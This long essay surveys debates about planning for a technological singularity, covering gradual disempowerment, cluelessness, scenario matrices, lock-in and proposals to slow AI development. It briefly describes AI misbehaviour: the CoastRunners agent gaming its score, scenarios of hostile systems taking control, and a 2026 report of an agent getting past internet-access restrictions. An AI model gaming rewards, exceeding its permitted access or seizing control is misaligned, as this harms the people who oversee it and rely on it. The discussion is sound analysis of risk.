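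In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined an extreme case of this, a society with structures more complex and intelligent than anything on Earth today, but with no conscious beings and nobody whose welfare matters. He called it "a Disneyland with no children." It could arise without anyone wanting it. Uploads might hand over parts of their thinking to specialised programs that did the work more cheaply, until firms could assemble workers entirely from such programs instead of hiring whole minds. Every step would cut costs, and output might keep rising after the last conscious worker had gone. Such a world would be Pareto efficient, because no change could make anyone in it better off.

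Bostrom offered this as an extreme possibility. It could happen only if unconscious machines could do every job at least as cheaply as conscious ones. If every sufficiently capable mind turned out to be conscious, there would still be someone to benefit, though they might not be human.

*Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people to take part. If machines take over the work, institutions will no longer have this second reason to serve people. People would still be alive, but they may gradually lose their influence without any machine deliberately seizing power.

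For example, a government might spend $10 billion a year on schools, which raises wages by $50 billion. If it taxes wages at 30 per cent, it gets $15 billion back, so even a government that cared only about its budget would keep the schools open. If machines did all the paid work, schooling would no longer raise wages, and the same government could save $10 billion by closing the schools. Voters could still demand schools, but the government would no longer have a financial reason to fund them.

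The process could begin before machines work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first have to compete with teams that combine people and AI assistants. If the assistants' influence makes these teams' work reflect human values less, but the teams still win because they are more efficient, an increasing share of important work will drift away from what people value. For example, a newspaper whose staff let an assistant choose the topics might publish three times as many articles and drive a more careful rival out of business.

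*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) calls some of these savings "false efficiency" because organisations make them by using up human skills they still depend on. A software company that replaces its trainees with AI saves their salaries this year, but in ten years it may have no experienced engineers to check the AI's work. If machines can check the work better by then, the company's accounts will show no loss. Society may still have lost the people who could take over if the machines' goals turned out to be wrong, and the company has no reason to count that loss.

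### Replies to gradual disempowerment

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical post, accepts that people may no longer earn wages but argues that some will still own shares, land and machines, which could bring in a large income. The critic finds the disempowerment argument convincing only if the machines do not do what people want, or if a few people end up with most of the power. But the critic concedes that only a small fraction of people would own such assets, so this reply offers little reassurance to everyone else.

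In a discussion of the post *Also very rough response*, one of the paper's authors answered that property is safe only as long as the state protects it. A colleague added that someone who loses her savings can still live on her wages, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. If nobody earns wages, anyone who loses their savings faces the same risk as the pensioner.

They also disagreed about whether legal ownership would give people real control. The author pointed out that the British tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, although he no longer decides how much to collect or how to spend it. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed after a civil war, and later kings gave up power partly because they knew what had happened to others. On this view, the history of monarchy is a better precedent for a violent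 takeover by machines than for a gradual loss of influence.

The critic also asked what would stop officials from noticing that a government's AI systems had begun to serve the institution instead of the people in charge, and changing the systems' goals. The author had already argued that the people nominally in charge of a large organisation serve it more than they direct it. If so, officials might notice the change and still think it was their duty to allow it.

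In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the theory includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People notice when they are losing influence, and organise. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules about AI. Jedlička also expects the United States, the European Union and China to develop in different ways, so people might lose influence in one region and keep it in another.

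Any calculation of efficiency has to include the cost of this resistance. A factory that saves $1 million by replacing its workers and then loses $3 million to sabotage has lost $2 million overall. But the screenwriters had power because the studios needed scripts. If machines could write scripts that audiences liked just as much, a strike would cost the studios very little, which is what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Jedlička notes that they also assume security forces equipped with AI would hold back a revolt.

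*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that people are permanently disempowered only if they lose their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. A town that lets a machine run its water supply has lost little if it can change the machine's instructions or return to human operators. But to keep that ability, the town has to pay for trained staff and manual controls that it may never need. An accountant who counts only the cost per litre of water will see this spending as waste, and so would a superintelligence whose only goal was to lower that cost.

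### Would a superintelligence define efficiency for itself?

If a superintelligence reshaped the world to suit its own goals, "efficient" might come to mean whatever served those goals. One objection is that its makers would give it those goals. Bostrom's track hypothesis relies on this idea, since he expected the first superintelligences to keep whatever basic values people gave them. The machine would then find better ways to reach its goals, but efficiency would still be judged by goals that people had chosen.

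Makers do not always give a machine the goal they have in mind. Armstrong and Mindermann mention CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an AI learned to crash around in circles instead of finishing the course, because this earned it a high score. Its makers wanted it to race but rewarded it for points, so its behavior was efficient by the standard they had built into it.

Even if the makers choose the right goal, they will leave some details open. Suppose a city asks a superintelligence to reduce road deaths efficiently. A speed limit of 20 kilometres an hour would save many lives, but millions of people would spend longer travelling. Which limit is efficient depends on how many hours of travel are worth one life. The city could set that rate itself or require the machine to ask, but nobody can list every such choice in advance. The machine would therefore still define efficiency wherever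 its instructions didn't cover a choice.

Another objection is that competition, rather than any single mind, would set the standard. Suppose that one machine-run business reinvests all its profits and grows by 10 per cent a month, while another spends a tenth of its profits on poetry and grows by 9 per cent. If they start at the same size, the first will be two and a half times as large after 100 months and about 96 times as large after 500. The machine running the second business may still consider poetry a good use of money, but the business will have little influence on the economy. As in Hanson's argument from selection, which practices spread depends on which survive competition, regardless of what individual minds value.

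Under this objection, a superintelligence could define efficiency for itself only if it had no serious rivals or could make them agree to limit competition. Otherwise, it could still choose its own goals, but it would fall behind its rivals if it devoted too many resources to anything that did not help it grow.

But competition does not necessarily favour growth for its own sake. Businesses compete for customers, so customers' wishes help determine what counts as a good result. If people still owned most of the wealth, a business that sold them poetry might outgrow one that only built more machines. The standard would then depend on who had money to spend, and the two sides in the debate over gradual disempowerment disagree about who that would be.

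Even competition may give no clear standard if minds can merge and divide, as Vinge expected. He called the way bacteria swap genes "much more efficient" than sex. It spreads useful genes efficiently but does not protect any particular bacterium. Similarly, a very large mind that had finished a complex problem might "find it more efficient to break down" into smaller ones. Splitting might be the best way to do the next job, but the large mind would no longer exist to benefit, and the smaller ones would not have existed when it made the decision.

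## How to plan for a future that cannot be described

In 1998 Bostrom pointed out that, if the strong unpredictability claim were true, people about to build superhuman machines would have no reason to steer towards the singularity in one way rather than another. If nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, they cannot know that careful preparation will lead to a better one than carelessness.

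Hanson shared Sandberg's worry that calling the future "unknowable" ends discussion, and repeated Sandberg's comparison with believers who call something the will of God. He wrote that some of Vinge's fans regularly scolded anyone who attempted an analysis, and he asked Vinge to scold them in return. Damien Broderick feared that people who put off the analysis because it seems too frightening or too silly may lose their chance to influence what happens.

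Vinge said he liked to speculate about superhumans despite his intuition that they were unknowable. He added that if there is a soft takeoff, "it is a matter of life and death that we do so." He did not say the same of a hard takeoff. In a 2005 talk at Accelerating Change, he compared its warning signs to those of an avalanche or an earthquake, and thought it might be beyond any rational planning.

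Planning can be worthwhile even if a soft takeoff seems unlikely. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance of a hard takeoff, in which plans make no difference, and a 20 per cent chance of a soft one, in which good plans raise the chance of survival by 10 percentage points. Planning then raises the overall chance of survival by 2 points, a large gain for some years of work by a few thousand people. Planning adds nothing in the hard takeoff only because the example assumes that even preparations made beforehand would fail.

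Vinge accepted part of Bostrom's objection. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) said that events after a singularity are as unimaginable as opera is to a flatworm, which makes long-term thinking impractical "almost by definition". On this view, planning more than fifty years ahead would be useful mainly if the singularity never came. Vinge (2010) thought that people still knew no more about the world after the singularity, but that the run-up to it was easier to study. Nearly all his practical advice is about the run-up.

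### When unknown effects cancel and when they do not

Philosophers call a more general form of Bostrom's objection *cluelessness*. In 2000 James Lenman argued against consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its results. He reasoned that most of an act's results lie in the distant future, where nobody can foresee them, so consequentialists have almost no basis for choosing between acts.

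The distant results of a small act can be enormous. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which changes when some of them conceive a child and therefore which child they have. Everything that child and his or her descendants do is then partly a result of the help.

Greaves uses the theory of random walks to show that so many good and bad effects generally do not balance out. If 10,000 later effects each save or end one life at random, the total will typically be about 80 lives away from zero, and this distance grows with the square root of the number of effects. Nobody can therefore be much more than 50 per cent confident that helping the old lady will turn out better than walking past.

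But people can choose by *expected value*, in which each possible result counts in proportion to its probability. Suppose that an act saves one life now and will also, by some unknown route, save or cost 1,000 lives later. If p is the probability that the later effect is good, the expected number of lives saved is

1 + 1,000p − 1,000(1 − p).

| Chance that the later effect is good | Expected lives saved |
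|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 50.1% | 3 |
| 49.9% | −1 |
| Somewhere from 40% to 60% | Somewhere from −199 to 201 |

At exactly 50 per cent, the later effects cancel in expectation and only the life saved now matters. Greaves calls this *simple cluelessness* and thinks it is harmless. A passer-by has no more reason to think that helping the old lady will lead to a future tyrant's birth than to think that refusing will. The post *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* argues similarly that the possibility of a future Hitler is no reason against an act unless the critic who raises it shows that the act makes him more likely.

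Lenman objected that this reasoning relies on the *principle of indifference*, the rule that people should give equal probabilities to possibilities when they have no evidence favouring any of them. The principle can produce contradictions. Greaves imagines drawing a book of unknown colour from a shelf. If the possibilities are "red" and "not red", the chance of red is a half, but if they are ten different colours, it is a tenth. She thinks the principle is still safe when two possibilities differ only in which act leads to which result. It is much less safe for estimating the probability of a good world after the singularity, which is a half if the possibilities are good and bad, but a quarter if they are flourishing, poverty, slavery and extinction.

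The rows below 50 per cent in the table show why a slight reason to expect harm can matter more than a certain benefit. Greaves uses the term *complex cluelessness* for cases where there are reasons to think that one act's unforeseeable results will tend to be better than another's, other reasons to think that they will tend to be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Her example is a charity that prevents deaths from malaria. Saving children may increase the population, and there are serious arguments both that this would be good in the long run and that it would be bad.

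Choices about superhuman machines are mostly of this kind. A government that restricts its AI laboratories may give researchers time to make the machines safe, or it may let a more reckless country build them first. Both effects are plausible, and neither cancels the other. So Bostrom's objection overstates the difficulty for people who are completely ignorant, because they could still be guided by the results they can foresee. The objection is stronger when people know a little and cannot agree on what their knowledge implies.

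Joanna Burch-Brown's *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) replies to Lenman with a statistical argument. Even if nobody can trace the results of a single act, she argues, there is good reason to believe that certain patterns of action tend to have better results, and people can base their strategies on those patterns. Honesty and keeping the peace are plausible examples. The argument helps least with a singularity, because people have no earlier ones to learn the patterns from.

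### Starting an avalanche and watching for signs

Vinge believed that nobody could prevent the singularity if it was possible at all, but that people were free to set the initial conditions so that the outcome would be less hostile to them. "Even the largest avalanche is triggered by small things," he wrote in 1993, though he admitted that it may not be clear which small action is the right one.

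Vinge proposed amplifying human intelligence, which he hoped would let people take part in the transition instead of watching it. By the end of his discussion he was sure only that it might provide more options, because amplifying a few individuals could create "a rather sinister elite". In 2005 he added a friend's warning that humans carry millions of years of violent evolutionary history, which a machine designed from scratch might lack. He suggested spreading the benefits to as many people as possible and encouraging public research, since nobody could ban secret military work.

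In *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, the philosopher Simon Friederich (2025) uses a distinction that helps to explain which actions are worth trying. A cause is *insensitive* if it would have the same effect under many different conditions, as a light switch works in any weather. A *sensitive* cause has its effect only because countless other details happen to be right, as when a delay leads two strangers to meet. Someone who starts an avalanche by dislodging a stone above a village cannot choose where each block of snow will land, but evacuating the village protects people wherever the snow lands. Planners should look for measures that, like evacuation, work under many different conditions, such as stocks of food or hospitals that can run without a computer network.

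Friederich doubts that people can do as well when they aim at the distant future directly. He argues that serious attempts to shape it have effects that are inherently hard to predict, and so tend to backfire. OpenAI is arguably an example. Its founders set it up in 2015 partly because they feared that a single company would control advanced AI, and its success then drove several other companies to move faster.

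Vinge's other method was to watch for symptoms. A symptom is useful if it is more likely in one future than in another. Suppose a planner puts the chance of a singularity at 50 per cent, and some change in programming would occur in 80 per cent of futures that lead to one and 40 per cent of those that don't. Seeing the change should raise the planner's estimate to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or 67 per cent. A second, independent symptom of the same strength would raise it to 80 per cent.

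Some of Vinge's symptoms would be evidence against a singularity. In his 2007 talk, he described software projects failing so badly that no amount of money could disguise it. Demand for faster hardware would then fall because nobody could exploit it, and manufacturers would slow down even though physics allowed further progress. One symptom would point the other way. He told Sandberg in 1998 that a singularity was probably developing if the most effective research organisations no longer had shortages of scientists and engineers.

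Many signs of whether a singularity is coming are ambiguous. Vinge conceded that some large software disasters would happen even on the way to a singularity, so they are weaker evidence against one than they first appear. A hard takeoff might give no warning. Even an unmistakable sign would show only that something is coming, so a government that has not decided in advance how to respond may use up the remaining time debating it.

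### Porter's matrix

In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) warned programmers not to believe a trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", or any single grand projection. He recommended working out several credible scenarios and using them to decide which symptoms to watch for, which opportunities to take and perhaps which futures to prevent. One of his four scenarios was a collapse in which semiconductors fail everywhere. He proposed encouraging hobbyists who build things without semiconductors, because even a few such people might save civilisation.

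Mitchell Porter had suggested a more systematic method in 1998. A planner lists the questions on which existing scenarios disagree and gives each question its own axis in a matrix. Every combination of answers is then a cell, and an empty cell is a scenario that nobody has developed. With three yes-or-no questions there are 2 × 2 × 2, or eight, cells:

| Does the takeoff last years? | Do several independent powers remain? | Do the strongest machines care about people? | What the world might be like | What would help |
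|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Helpful machines serve rival owners | Laws that people can revise as they learn |
| Yes | Yes | No | People gradually lose influence | Keeping the skills and legal power to replace machines |
| Yes | No | Yes | One group slowly becomes dominant | Limits on its power while others can still enforce them |
| Yes | No | No | One hostile system slowly gains control | Inspectors who can stop it early |
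| No | Yes | Yes | Several countries suddenly have powerful helpers | Treaties signed beforehand |
| No | Yes | No | Hostile systems compete over people's heads | Testing machines' goals beforehand, and shelters |
| No | No | Yes | One friendly system decides nearly everything | Settling beforehand whom it should serve |
| No | No | No | One hostile system takes over quickly | Only work that prevents it from being built |

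Unlike a single forecast, the table lets a planner choose some priorities without deciding which cell is most likely. In all four cells with a short takeoff, nearly everything useful has to be done before the takeoff begins. Learning how to check a machine's goals matters in every cell, because it affects whether the answer to the third question is yes.

Ten yes-or-no questions produce 1,024 cells, too many to write a plan for each. Vinge liked Porter's "spreadsheet" approach for this subject and thought that almost every cell would contain stories for a science fiction writer, but he noted that planners often do better with three or four scenarios. The layout also makes it easy to treat every cell as equally likely, which repeats the mistake about the coloured books. Two answers may even be nearly incompatible, for example if a very short takeoff almost always leaves a single power.

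A matrix also contains only questions somebody has thought to ask. A planner in 1900 might have asked whether coal would run out and whether there would be a war in Europe, but would not have included an axis for antibiotics. Vinge admitted, in effect, that scenarios do not cover every possible surprise. He hoped only that they would leave people more flexible than betting everything on one vision would.

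### Keeping options open

If people expect to know more later, they have a reason to postpone decisions they cannot reverse. Suppose a parliament is considering giving machines a permanent right to own land. Granting the right is equally likely to be worth +100 or −100, so granting it now has an expected value of zero. If a study costing 10 would reveal the answer, the parliament could wait for the result and grant the right only if doing so is worth +100. Waiting would then have an expected value of ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 − 10, or 40.

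Waiting is worth less if somebody else may decide the matter first. If there is an even chance that machines will acquire the land through human agents during the study and keep it permanently, the expected value falls to 15. It would be negative if the parliament learned nothing from the study.

Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford, proposed postponing on the largest scale in *The Precipice* (2020). Humanity would first make itself safe from extinction and then enter a *long reflection*, perhaps lasting centuries, to work out what kind of future is best before doing anything irreversible. This answers Bostrom's objection by aiming for conditions in which people can decide well later, so nobody has to describe the final state in advance.

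Hanson attacked the idea in 2021. He argued that keeping some groups from changing themselves or leaving for other stars would require a strong world government, which might never give up its power. The philosopher William MacAskill, who supports a long reflection, recognises a similar paradox: people may have to make some institutions permanent to stop anyone from making everything else permanent.

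In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider what to do if nobody can arrange such a pause. They think AI could compress a century of technical progress into a decade or less. At ten times the historical speed, the three years between the start of the Manhattan Project and the bombing of Hiroshima would take less than four months. The thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would take about 31 hours, but parliaments and courts would not work ten times as fast.

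MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a rapid series of hard-to-reverse decisions about new weapons, the rights of digital minds and ownership of resources in space. They argue that not all decisions can be left to a superintelligence, which would presumably decide better, because some will come before anyone has one worth trusting. One of these is the decision about who controls the first superintelligence. Some opportunities also exist only before superintelligence arrives. For example, two countries that each have an even chance of winning a race may agree to share its benefits, but the winner has little reason to agree once the race is over.

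In their later paper *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a very good future is hard to reach, because a future could seem wonderful to the people in it and still lose most of its possible value through one serious moral mistake, such as ignoring the suffering of digital minds. If so, keeping options open is not enough, because people would also have to choose well among them. MacAskill has since used the word *viatopia* for a state of society from which people are likely to reach a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. The aim is attractive, but planners who disagree about what is good may also disagree about which state leads there.

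Vinge valued a different kind of option. In 2007 he complained that humanity's experience was "perilously narrow" because it had only one history to observe. Doctors learned about heart disease by following thousands of people in Framingham, Massachusetts, and he hoped that self-sufficient settlements in space would eventually provide hundreds of separate histories to compare. But that would take centuries, and he expected a singularity within decades. In 2010 he made a similar argument for why machines should keep humans around, as "the all-purpose backup" in case of the disasters that can happen to any being.

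### Lock-in and a more predictable future

Keeping options open is urgent only if early decisions can last. Most have not, because empires fall, heirs ignore their parents' wishes, and officials reinterpret constitutions. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could remove these causes of change. An institution run by AI systems, they argue, could preserve detailed values and pursue them competently for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

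The argument starts with digital storage. Suppose each copy of one binary digit has a 1 per cent chance of flipping in a year. A single copy would soon be unreliable. If a machine keeps fifteen copies and resets them all to the majority value every year, an error survives only when at least eight flip in the same year, and the chance of that is less than one in a trillion. The same method works for longer messages, with somewhat more copies of each digit.

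Two centuries of argument over the American constitution show that preserving words does not preserve their meaning. The three researchers reply that the institution could also store the minds that interpret the words. If a new case came up after 10,000 years, it could run uploads of its founders, or an AI system exactly as they left it, and ask what they had meant. It could also check its other systems against these stored minds and replace any that had drifted. If it were far stronger than every possible rival, neither revolution nor conquest would end it.

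Lock-in would make the later world more predictable for anyone who knew the preserved values, much as in Bostrom's track hypothesis, but it would not make that world predictable now. Someone watching a ball balanced on a ridge may have no idea which way it will roll, but can forecast its position for years once it settles in a valley. Lock-in would therefore make early decisions more important for a planner without making their effects easier to foresee.

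The storage calculation also assumes that the copies fail independently, but a flaw in the program that checks them could corrupt all fifteen at once. An institution meant to last a million years has a long time to run into a flaw that its founders missed. Stored founders might be baffled by a case that involves concepts they never had. The argument shows that lock-in is possible, but not that anyone will have the power or the desire to achieve it. Several equal powers might block one another, unless they agreed to lock in a compromise.

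### Buying time

Another response to ignorance is to slow development until people know more. Suppose researchers need six years to learn how to check a machine's goals, and companies will build a dangerous machine in four. Halving the companies' pace would give the researchers eight years, which is enough. But if the researchers can make progress only by studying the newest machines, halving the pace also stretches their six years to twelve, and they are still too late. The value of a delay therefore depends on how much of the research can be done without more powerful machines.

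Proposals of this kind became prominent in the AI industry in 2026, first with a July letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" and then with "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay published on 12 September by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei wanted independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, the companies to coordinate their pace, and governments to cooperate across borders. Each measure is a way of using time to reduce a particular kind of ignorance. Evaluators can find out what a model does before its makers train the next one, and coordination lets a company wait for their findings without having to guess whether its rivals are waiting too.

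Vinge had given the main counterargument in 1993. All advances in automation bring such economic and military advantages, he wrote, that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first." A careful company that is two years ahead of a careless one can wait at most two years before it loses the lead. This is a good argument against one company or country stopping alone for long, but a weaker one against an agreement that everyone can verify. In his 1998 replies, Vinge himself imagined what might happen without such an agreement, with two states racing to build military superintelligence, spying on each other and taking ever greater risks in the final hours. He thought that this "might be a real extinction event".

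Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that a general slowdown was unnecessary, though he pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. President Trump said that the United States would not slow down. These answers do not resolve the complex cluelessness, because delay can also do harm. People may die waiting for a medicine that would have cured them, and a long pause might let secret projects catch up with public ones.

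Within two weeks of Amodei's essay, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got past restrictions on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. The company said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. The length of the pause therefore depends on what people learn instead of on a set date, but OpenAI decides for itself when it has learned enough. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks, with the next exchange due by November.
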